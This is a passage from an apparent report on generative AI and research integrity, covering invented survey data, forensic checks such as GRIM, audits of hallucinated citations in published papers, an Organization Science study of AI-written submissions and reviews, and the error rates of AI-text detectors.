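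A larger test of survey answers was more reassuring. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a real survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 questions on work and organisational change. They gave 37 language models the respondents' profiles and had the models answer in their place. The models got the direction of most relationships right, but they used too little of the scale, as if every employee avoided strong opinions. A simple classifier could tell each model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly.

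But the classifier could learn from the real survey, while a reviewer with doubts about a manuscript has only the author's file. The models were also being used to answer questions, not to deceive anyone. The best of them did no better than an ordinary statistical method that copied the patterns in other respondents' answers. People who know some statistics could therefore have faked a plausible survey long before ChatGPT, and language models make this possible for people who don't know statistics.

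Interview data may be even easier to invent than survey answers. In a case study from health science, *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability*, researchers used ChatGPT to write example master's theses, including the data, and judged them good enough to pass. The grade means little because they were judging their own work, but they also found it "surprisingly easy" to generate research data, especially qualitative data. This is plausible because a survey file has averages and correlations that may look wrong, while a transcript only has to read like a conversation. Real interviewees also ramble and contradict themselves, so an odd passage doesn't prove fraud.

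### An average that cannot exist

Some invented results are arithmetically impossible. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people answered a question in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that their average was 3.47. Their answers would have to add up to about 86.75, but the total must be a whole number. The closest possible averages are 3.44, from a total of 86, and 3.48, from a total of 87.

Nick Brown and James Heathers developed a method called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks whether a reported average of whole-number answers is possible given the number of respondents. With 25 respondents, only 25 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so a fraudster who picks an average at random has a 75% chance of picking an impossible one. The chance of picking three possible averages in a row is 0.25³, or less than 2%. With 100 respondents, every ending is possible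 and the check no longer detects anything.

Anyone applying the check has to know exactly what the number measures. If 3.47 were the average of four questions, 25 people would have given 100 answers, which could add up to 347. Mistakes are also common in honest work. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers had 71 psychology articles they could check with the method, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Few of those articles are likely to be fraudulent. An impossible number is a reason to ask for the data, but the explanation is often a typing error or a few people who skipped the question.

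Such checks can still uncover serious problems. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, describe how investigators found about 150 inconsistencies in four papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. A related method reconstructs sets of answers that would produce a reported average and spread. For one of the lab's studies, it implied that some small children had eaten at least 46 carrots. Journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's papers.

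GRIM works against people who invent a summary without inventing the individual answers behind it, as the 2021 hoaxers did. A chatbot without tools does much the same when it writes a table. But if a program generates 25 individual answers and then calculates their average, that average is always possible, and the table matches the data file even though nobody answered any questions. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) also notes that GRIM and similar tools were not designed for papers whose tables come entirely from a language model.

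To catch a simulated dataset, an investigator has to compare it with real ones. They can check whether the correlations are too strong, or whether different groups have suspiciously similar spreads. This takes expertise and good data from comparable studies, which may not exist for a new topic, and it can establish only how likely it is that the data were simulated.

### Records outside the data file

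Access to the raw data still helps expose fabrication. Junior researchers who saw the datasets of the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel noticed many duplicated rows, which no table in a published article would have shown. But an author can now share a fabricated dataset openly, as *Open Science at the generative AI turn* warns, and readers may trust the paper more because of it.

Records that somebody else holds are harder to fake. A survey company has an invoice and a log of when each answer arrived, and a university has an ethics application. Interviewers may have recordings and consent forms, which a journal could ask a trusted person to inspect in confidence. No single record is conclusive. An ethics approval, for example, shows only that someone planned a study. But a fraudster would have to make all the records agree. The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized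 by forensic experts?* made a similar argument about an AI-generated clinical trial, which had no registry entry and no backup records.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data, mainly prevents HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first). It does not stop fabrication, since someone can register a plan and then invent results that follow it. However, a good plan states how many people the researchers will recruit, where and when, and an investigator can check those details with the survey company.

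These safeguards do little against machine respondents, because the invoice, the log and the plan would all be genuine, and the author would pass any investigation. Only the survey company, or tests built into the survey, could detect them.

### Why there are few confirmed cases

The well-known fabricators in psychology predate ChatGPT. Crone and Green report that Stapel invented data for 55 publications and for the theses of ten doctoral students. None of the cases they describe involved a language model. The manuscript about an Ottoman election that never took place is closer to this report's subject, but nobody has established who or what produced its numbers.

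AI-invented data could be common despite the lack of well-documented cases, because proving fabrication usually takes a confession, a whistleblower or a university with the power to demand records. When investigators asked the psychologist Dirk Smeesters for his original data, he said he had lost them when a home computer died. About 2% of scientists have admitted in anonymous surveys to research misconduct at least once, whereas journals have retracted fewer than one in 10,000 psychology articles for it. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of articles, but they suggest that most misconduct never comes to light. Even if an investigator proves that a dataset is false, it may be impossible to tell whether someone made it up with a language model, in a spreadsheet or by hand.

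### Openly simulated samples

Some researchers openly use language models to answer surveys. They call the results "silicon samples" and use them to try out a questionnaire before paying real respondents, or to study the models themselves. A paper is fabricated if the author presents these simulated answers as coming from people, but not if it clearly describes the respondents as simulated. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* lists submitting AI-generated fake data among the clear cases of misconduct under US federal policy. The preprint server SocArXiv has a separate rule for research on simulated subjects.

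Simulated survey answers can give wrong results even when they are honestly labelled. In the Lithuanian survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven explanations in which one attitude affects work performance through another. For four of them, the simulated employees' answers showed a statistically significant effect that the real employees' answers did not.

Simulated answers are safer to use alongside real ones. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating a model's predictions as potentially informative observations, but warned that predicted and observed behaviour are often not interchangeable. Suppose a researcher surveys 300 people and also has a model predict their answers. Comparing the two shows how far the model is wrong, and the researcher can use that error to correct the model's predictions for a larger group. This makes the estimate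 more precise if the predictions are good, and if they are poor, the researcher finds out and still has the 300 real answers.

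## Fake references in papers that had passed review

Readers usually can't inspect a survey's raw answers, but they can look up the works a paper cites, though few do. At *Security Dialogue*, an international relations journal based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a manuscript passed at least ten editors and two rounds of review before the managing editor noticed a plausible citation to an article that didn't exist.

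The editor and reviewers could each have missed a fake reference without being careless. An editor deciding whether to send a manuscript out for review reads the argument and perhaps skims the references to see which debates the author knows. Reviewers look for important works that are missing, and have little reason to ask whether the listed ones exist. In the second round, they mainly check whether the author has answered their comments. Each can also assume that an earlier reader would have spotted a problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references.

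Fake references are also convincing. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examined one produced by a language model. Its first author has published on the subject, the co-authors have written with that person, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. Such a reference may fool a specialist more easily than a layperson, because the specialist recognises the names.

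The managing editor now also checks whether the works cited are those an expert would use. Looking up titles would expose an invented article, but not a list of real works that an author took from a chatbot and never read. Such lists tend to favour famous works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an experiment in which three models suggested references to fill the gaps in 166 machine learning papers. Only 64–68% of the suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had originally cited. An expert would also cite specialised studies that few outsiders know. But the check requires knowledge of the field, and an editor could wrongly suspect a newcomer who has good reasons for an unusual reading list.

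### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how common fake ones are. Three of their four sources are preprint servers, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

| Source | Main subjects | Papers checked | Estimated share of references that do not exist, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
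|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

A program first compared the cited titles with two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a record there or if several papers cited it, so a fake title that several papers had cited could pass as real.

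Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the normal error rate and counted only the increase above it. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references did not exist. This method estimates the share of fake references in a large collection but does not identify which ones are fake. It assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old rate.

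The increase was steepest from mid-2024. The researchers estimated 146,932 nonexistent citations across the four sources in 2025. Their 2025 data ended in August, and they assumed the trend continued until December.

SSRN, the main source for social science, had the highest rate of fake references at 1.91%, nearly five times arXiv's. At that rate, a paper with 50 references would contain about one fake on average, but the fakes are not spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues argue that across their data the problem comes from many papers with a few fakes each, rather than from a few very bad papers. SSRN seems to have many of both kinds. The share of its papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 points in each of the other sources. If those papers had reference lists of ordinary length, they could account for more than half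 of SSRN's rate.

The SSRN figures are also less certain than the others. The full texts are not publicly available, so the researchers used reference lists from Crossref, the DOI registry. A rate of 1.91% and a count of 767 imply only about 40,000 references for August 2025, very few for a source that supplied almost 27 million in total. Crossref may have had lists for only some of the newest papers, and those may not be typical.

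Zhao and colleagues tested whether peer review removes fake references by comparing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. They found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained after publication. These were biology papers, but reviewers in other fields miss fakes for much the same reasons. arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check references, also let through an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent ones, though arXiv has since introduced penalties, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

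### The *Lancet* audit

A second large audit covers only biomedical papers, so its rates do not apply to social science. *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reports on 2.47 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

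Topaz and colleagues tried to identify individual fakes with a program. They took references that carried a PubMed identifier, compared each citation with the record for that identifier, and had a language model set aside likely formatting errors. They then searched four databases for the remaining titles. Three reviewers examined 500 results without knowing how the program had classified them, and found that 91% of the references it had classified as fabricated were fabricated. The team did not measure how many fakes the program missed.

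The *Lancet* audit probably missed many fake references. It found 4,046 in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that number for PubMed Central in one month. The audit could not count fake references without a PubMed identifier, and 23% of all references had none. The higher estimate may count as fake some real works that the databases had not yet added. The trend is more certain than the level, since two teams using different methods both found that the rate began to rise sharply in mid-2024.

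A smaller check by *Nature* covered all subjects. Naddaf and Quill reported that a company's AI tool screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature* staff then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate among the screened publications held everywhere, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications would contain such a reference.

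The highest figure from a social science journal is for submissions. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that in January 2026 she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find citations that only partly match published bibliographies, then looks them up herself. This is one month at one journal, but it suggests that authors submit more fake references than end up in published papers.

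### How a computer checks a reference

An automated checker has to find the reference list, split it into entries, and identify the title, authors and journal in each. It then searches one or more databases and scores how closely the best result resembles the citation. If the score is too low, it flags the reference for a person to look up.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked references in the proceedings of four computing conferences and accepted only exact matches. This left about five to ten references per paper to check by hand, most of them real. Accepting looser matches would have saved them work, but could have let through a fake whose title resembled a real one. They found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in those of 2025.

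Even a good matcher produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. In Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time*, the better of two methods found 94.6% of the links it should have, so it missed about 5%. If a checker with a 5% miss rate examined 10,000 references and 2% were fake, close to SSRN's estimated rate, it would flag the 200 fakes but also 490 of the 9,800 real references. About 71% of the flagged references would be real.

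In *Nature*'s check, 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications cited only genuine works. Another 13 remained unclear, in some cases because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. The proportion of false alarms could easily be higher in social science and history. Many old books have no DOI and exist in several editions, and the translation of a German classic may have a different title, publisher and year from the original. A historian who cites a letter gives the archive and box number, which no bibliographic database contains. Researchers also rely on reports by ministries, charities and think tanks, which academic indexes often leave out. A journal that automatically rejected unmatched references would therefore be hardest on historians and people who study countries outside the English-speaking world.

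*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an audit of references can be badly wrong. In January, İlter had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 review articles about language models could not be traced to a source. İlter rechecked the result after a reader's question and withdrew it in November. The original program had read the citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, and it had mistaken pieces of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it flagged corresponded to a fabricated reference.

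İlter then read the lists from the articles' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because they measured an increase, which a PDF error equally common in 2021 and 2025 would not affect.

Nine of the 13 fakes combined parts of real publications. One had the correct identifier of a real preprint, but its author list was fictitious and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. A program that looked up only the identifier would have approved it. An automated comparison of authors caught only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to find the others.

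### Fakes that enter the databases

Checkers also depend on databases that contain errors. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* reported about 150,000 links to the wrong Springer Nature articles, three quarters of them created by Crossref's own automated matching. The references gave "1" as the first page, although the journals number their articles rather than their pages.

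Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they could not match to any real publication. An author who searches for the title may take the entry as proof that the work exists. Bienz and colleagues traced one citation that had seemed untraceable to an unfinished text with empty figures, which someone had uploaded to ResearchGate on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

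Fake references cause problems for the people named in them. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* describes a lecturer who asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a 2023 paper on online learning to share with his students, but they had never written it. PRIO's *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution* points out that a journal's correction may not remove the fake reference from the internet.

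### Whether the study is fake too

In April 2025 the *Journal of Academic Ethics* published an article on whistleblowing by people with disabilities in Ethiopian public educational institutions. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, wanted to read some of the works it cited and could not find them. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that she checked all 29 references and concluded that at least 19 were fabricated. Some credited real researchers with titles they had never written, and others gave a volume and page number that led to a different article. Eleven cited the *Journal of Business Ethics*, which has the same publisher, Springer Nature.

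The corresponding author admitted that the references came from ChatGPT but insisted that the study and its data were genuine, which may be true. The fake references prove that the authors did not read the works they cited and are good reason to ask for the interview or survey records, but they don't show whether anyone collected data in Ethiopia.

In a similar case from demography, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied the fall in Hong Kong's birth rate using official census figures from 1981 to 2021, which anyone can still get and use to repeat the calculations. At least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist, but the journal initially defended it, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The corresponding author told reporters that the lead author, a doctoral student, had used AI to help with referencing and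 had not verified the results. The University of Hong Kong confirmed in December that AI had generated nonexistent references, and the journal retracted the paper (RTHK, 2025).

Experts disagree about whether a journal should retract such a paper. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former editors of medical journals argued that it always should, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper and retractions would make others more careful. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, thought a correction was fairer when one or two incidental references were fake. Only one or two references were fabricated in 91% of the affected papers, and Topaz attributed many of these to honest mistakes. But the audit did not separate references that mattered to a paper's conclusions from less important ones. By the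 time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

The integrity researcher David Resnik thinks the decision depends on the reference's role in the paper. This seems the better rule, and it is stricter for some kinds of social science than for others. Removing a fake background reference from the Hong Kong paper would leave its census analysis intact. But a literature review uses earlier works as its data, and a conceptual article may rest entirely on other scholars' arguments, so little would remain of either if those works did not exist.

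A wrong reference can also hide a real source. According to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, at least nine of the 31 references in a 2026 editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* cited works that did not exist or gave the wrong authors or journals. One passage paraphrased a real article but cited a nonexistent paper instead, so the real authors got no credit. The publisher is investigating.

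Papers with fake references sometimes show other signs of carelessness. *Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal*, by Stephen Vainker, a school teacher with a doctorate, reports between three and 21 apparent fakes in each article. One article printed the same graph as two different figures. Another used only existing data but stated that all participants had given informed consent. A reviewer could have noticed either fault without looking up any references.

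Real references don't prove that a paper is honest either. The references in Sokal's 1996 parody were all real. Some AI tools now take citations directly from a database, which almost eliminates invented works, but Tay (2025) warned in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that these tools can still misrepresent a source. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real works were a bigger problem than invented ones. Finding such citations requires reading the cited work and comparing it with the claim.

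## What one management journal found in its own submissions

The reference audits covered papers that authors had already posted or published, and journals rarely release data on the submissions they reject. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, released such data in April 2026. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 peer reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The four researchers are all editors of the journal and wrote the study as its AI task force. They could see every abstract and decision, so they could compare outcomes for manuscripts with different amounts of AI-written text.

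They studied who or what wrote the prose, and did not check whether the data or references in any manuscript were real. A manuscript written by AI can still report real research.

### How the editors measured AI writing

The editors used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that scores text from 0 to 100%. For a long text, Pangram scores each section of about 400 words, and the editors averaged those scores. An abstract usually fits in one section. Its score combines the program's confidence that AI was involved with the share of the text it attributes to AI, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a language model wrote 40% of the words.

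Gartenberg and colleagues sorted the abstracts into four bands by score. They took a score below 15% to mean little or no AI writing, 15–30% to mean that the author had kept the main creative role, 30–70% to mean that the author had handed over much more control, and above 70% to mean that the text was mostly AI-generated. They called these thresholds judgement calls. Their own article, which they outlined and polished with some help from Claude, scored 8.8%.

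Almost two years of the abstracts date from before ChatGPT's release, so they show how often Pangram flags human writing by mistake. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* gives totals for the whole period, and subtracting the later manuscripts leaves 2,022 earlier ones. About 5% of these scored 15–30%, roughly 0.5% scored 30–70%, and at most two scored above 70%. False alarms at high scores were therefore very rare. The 15–30% band is less reliable. At the earlier error rate, about 140 of its 771 abstracts from after ChatGPT's release could be entirely human work.

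The editors relied on abstracts because the journal's database does not allow automated downloads of full texts, and scoring all the full texts would have cost another $10,000. To check whether abstracts represent their papers, they scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Those with abstracts above 70% had high scores throughout, though somewhat lower in the methods and results than in the introduction, theory and discussion. But some manuscripts with low-scoring abstracts contained a lot of AI text in later sections. Abstracts are therefore a reasonable guide on average but unreliable for individual manuscripts, and the study may underestimate how much AI writing the journal received.

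### The 42% rise in submissions

The study's best-known figure is a 42% rise in submissions after the release of ChatGPT. This figure compares January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025, so it doesn't measure growth since the release in November 2022. Gartenberg and colleagues described the first period as "before ChatGPT", but 12 of its 23 months came after the release. If AI had already raised submissions in 2023, the comparison understates the increase.

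The editors attributed nearly all the growth to AI. The number of abstracts scoring below 15% fell, so the whole increase came from the three higher bands. By February 2026, most abstracts scored above 15%.

That doesn't quite prove that AI caused the growth. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 manuscripts a month, all written by people, and now receives 80 of those and 62 written with AI. Twenty of the 62 may come from authors who would have submitted anyway but now use AI. The 42 extra manuscripts may exist because AI made them quick to produce, or because the field grew for other reasons and the additional authors used AI because it has become common. The first explanation seems more likely, partly because the pandemic increased the journal's submissions by only 20%. Gartenberg and colleagues also cite a study of three preprint servers in which researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more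 papers than those who did not.

### Harder to read

The editors also concluded that writing quality had declined, mainly on the basis of a formula called Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. Raising the average to 2.2 syllables lowers the score to about −5, so frequent use of long words like "operationalization" makes a large difference. The journal's abstracts scored 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021, and those with high AI scores were by far the hardest to read.

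The formula only counts words, sentences and syllables. Jana Thiel, a professor at the French business school EDHEC, objected that it measures what English-speaking readers find comfortable and not the depth of an argument. *In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) points out that the AI-written abstracts did better on other measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific claims. This is a fair objection to the word "quality". However, who uses AI does not fully explain the drop in readability. When the editors compared abstracts by the same author, those with an AI score near 100% were still about one standard deviation harder to read than those near zero.

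Polished prose may also have become a less useful sign of good research for editors. Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, who led the preprint study, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that bad writing used to go with weaker research. Among papers written with language models, the pattern is reversed, and complex, polished text often accompanies work that no journal has accepted.

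### What happened to the manuscripts

At *Organization Science*, a managing editor, a deputy editor and a senior editor each screen a manuscript before it goes to reviewers, so one desk rejection can take three people's time. The table covers the 4,715 manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release and have an AI score. The last two columns are calculated from the editors' figures.

| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Sent to reviewers | Invited to revise | Reviewed, but neither rejected nor invited | Manuscripts per invitation |
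|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 1,204 (43.7%) | 1,550 | 329 | 97 | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 300 (38.9%) | 471 | 101 | 58 | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 407 (56.8%) | 310 | 40 | 48 | 18 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 329 (69.6%) | 144 | 15 | 46 | 32 |

The journal handled about 32 manuscripts from the highest band for each one it invited the author to revise, compared with 8 from the lowest. Editors rejected most of the additional manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Among manuscripts that went to reviewers, the journal invited revisions for one in ten from the highest band and one in five from the lowest.

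The figure of 32 will probably fall. Almost a third of the reviewed manuscripts in the highest band had neither a rejection nor an invitation when the editors collected the data, presumably because many had arrived recently. If those 46 do as well as the ones already decided, seven more will get an invitation and the ratio will be about 21 to 1, still far worse than 8 to 1.

Gartenberg and colleagues wrote that desk rejections were nearly 30 percentage points more common for manuscripts with AI-writing scores above 30% than for those below. Their table shows a gap of only 19 points (61.8% against 42.7%). Manuscripts scoring 15–30% did slightly better than those with almost no AI writing, but the difference in invitations was not statistically significant.

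The editors believed their colleagues had rejected these manuscripts for being weak, probably without noticing that a language model had written them. They couldn't test this, and some of the journal's deputy editors read 250 submissions a year, which may well be enough to make them recognise the style and lose patience with it.

The journal has published very little of this text. Nearly all its published abstracts scored below 15%, and a few scored 15–30%. The task force also searched for rejected manuscripts in other journals and found 1.9% of those scoring above 70%, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 15%. None of the heavily AI-written ones had appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, but the low-scoring group includes manuscripts from 2021, which had years longer to be published.

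### Comparing manuscripts by the same author

Editors may reject AI-written papers because of the AI writing, or because people with weaker papers use more AI. To separate these explanations, the task force looked at first authors who had submitted more than once. If the same person's manuscripts fare equally well with and without AI writing, the writing probably didn't cause the rejections.

In this group, going from no AI writing to entirely AI writing was associated with a 25-point increase in the chance of desk rejection. When the editors compared each author's submissions only with that author's other submissions, the increase shrank to 5.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thiel argued that this should have been a headline instead of a footnote. In her view, the effect came entirely from which authors use AI heavily, so trying to reduce AI use might miss the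 real problem.

Her conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The margin of error around the 5.5 points runs from a decrease of about 6 points to an increase of about 17, so a real effect may remain. Authors may also save their best ideas for papers they write themselves. But the result does rule out a simple reading of the outcome table, that letting a model write up a sound paper multiplies its risk of rejection. Gartenberg and colleagues had already argued that the distinction makes little difference to the journal, which receives too many weak manuscripts either way.

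### Authors outside English-speaking countries

Many people hoped that language models would help researchers who do not write English easily. The task force did not know authors' first languages, so it identified teams whose members all worked at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries. These teams used more AI after ChatGPT's release, and their share of abstracts above 70% was about 4 percentage points higher than other teams'.

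AI writing did not seem to help teams from non-English-speaking countries. Their chance of desk rejection was 32 percentage points higher than that of other teams, even among manuscripts with the same AI score and readability. AI writing was associated with a further increase of 19 points, and this penalty was about the same for both groups. Among papers that reached reviewers, the AI penalty applied mainly to teams from English-speaking countries.

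The 32-point gap is larger than anything the study attributes to AI, and the study could not explain it. The editors mentioned topics, methods, theoretical framing and writing style as possible reasons. Thiel suspects that reviewers trained in one academic tradition undervalue arguments built in another. If she is right, a tool that only corrects the English cannot remove the disadvantage.

### Whether publication counts drive the growth

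Many business schools reward faculty for publishing in particular journals. The University of Texas at Dallas compiles a widely used list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*, and ranks the top 100 schools by how much they publish in them. Schools seldom reveal what they pay or promote people for, so the task force inferred it from what happened when the ranking began in 2005.

It calculated each school's average annual publications in the listed journals for 1990 to 2004 and for 2005 to 2020. It called the schools with an above-median increase "responders", on the assumption that they had started to reward these publications. It then paired 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published equally often before 2005. If counting publications encourages people to use AI to write more papers, submissions from the responders should have grown faster than those from the other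 schools once ChatGPT was available.

The 48 schools sent about 0.1 extra submissions per school per month, or about 58 a year in total. None of the extra submissions scored below 15%. The editors had classified the schools using data from before ChatGPT, so the tool can't have influenced the grouping.

The test supports a link between publication counts and the volume of AI-assisted submissions, but it is weak evidence on whether those counts produce the worst manuscripts, which are almost entirely machine-written. About 60% of the extra submissions were in the 15–30% band, where the editors thought the author was still in charge and where manuscripts did as well as those in any other band. Only 14% scored above 70%, and the increase in that top band was no longer statistically significant when the task force left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. A school could also have become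 a responder by hiring more researchers, without paying anyone a bonus.

Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief and a co-author of the study, did not blame junior researchers for responding to the rewards they face. In *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, an interview with his university, WashU, he said he wanted promotion committees to judge a few of a researcher's best contributions. He acknowledged that many public universities count publications because they worry about bias. The task force also suggested a submission fee that rises with the number of manuscripts an author has under review, although it was concerned about the effect on researchers with little money.

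### AI in the reviews

Reviewers use language models too. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* scored above 15%. The study covers only the reviews typed into the journal's system, about 79% of them, not those uploaded as PDFs.

The task force compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. AI-written reviews were much harder to read. They gave more attention to theory and less to data, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The editors measured attention by counting words, and their list for theory includes "framework" and "mechanism", so the shift may partly reflect words that language models tend to use. A real shift would be unfortunate, because a reviewer who says little about the data is unlikely to notice anything odd in them.

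Manuscripts with AI-written reviews were not significantly more likely to be rejected. The task force thought editors were probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. Thiel saw the result as a mild argument for openly using a well-designed AI reviewer, though how well such reviewers perform is a separate question. To keep each editor's workload roughly the same, the journal has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

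### What a detector can and can't establish

A detector can measure AI writing in a large group of papers even if it makes mistakes about individual ones. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, and the detector flags 99. Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

(9.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 10%

So about 100 of the manuscripts are AI-written, though nobody knows which ones. Of the 99 manuscripts the detector flagged, 90 are AI-written and 9 are human-written. At another journal, where only 10 of 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 10 human-written ones. More than half of its flags would be wrong, as with a reference checker when fakes are rare.

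The best detectors now wrongly flag far less human writing than that. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several and found that only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Some open-source programs in the same test misclassified up to 78% of human texts, according to a 2025 brief by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI). *Organization Science*'s editors used Pangram, the best detector in that comparison. Pangram gave them free credits and technical support, but the independent test and the journal's pre-ChatGPT abstracts both suggest that it rarely flags human writing.

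Pangram misses AI writing far more often than it wrongly flags human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten social science abstracts "fully human-written". The share it missed depended strongly on which model rewrote the abstracts. When authors switch to a model whose writing Pangram often misses, AI writing can therefore appear to decline, even in a trend measured across thousands of papers.

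False positives are also rare only for text that no model has touched. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on human-written abstracts from 2013–15, before and after a language model lightly edited them. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts written mostly by a model and 300 that people wrote and then had a model polish. At that rate, Pangram would flag 192 of the polished manuscripts, nearly twice the total number of machine-written ones. An editor who treated every flag as proof of a machine-written paper would usually be wrong.

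An AI detector's false positive rate depends heavily on which labels the user counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted, and much higher ones when "mixed" counted too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both detectors on 1,000 news articles and got conflicting results for 118. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had called AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human, so whether a journal flags a paper could depend on which detector it uses.

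The journal editors at Neyazi's 2026 workshop considered detectors too unreliable to base decisions on, and worried most about false accusations against people who write in a second language. *Organization Science* found no such bias in its abstracts from before ChatGPT, where teams from non-English-speaking countries scored no higher than others. The test covers one detector and uses an author's workplace to stand in for their language, so it can't show whether detectors are biased at other journals. The task force thought detectors could help editors decide which manuscripts to read more carefully, but opposed automatic rejection.

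Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify fabricated research. The 2021 hoax about a survey of professors could have scored zero, while the abstract of a study based on two years of interviews with factory workers could score above 90% if the researcher had Claude write it.

### Growth at other journals

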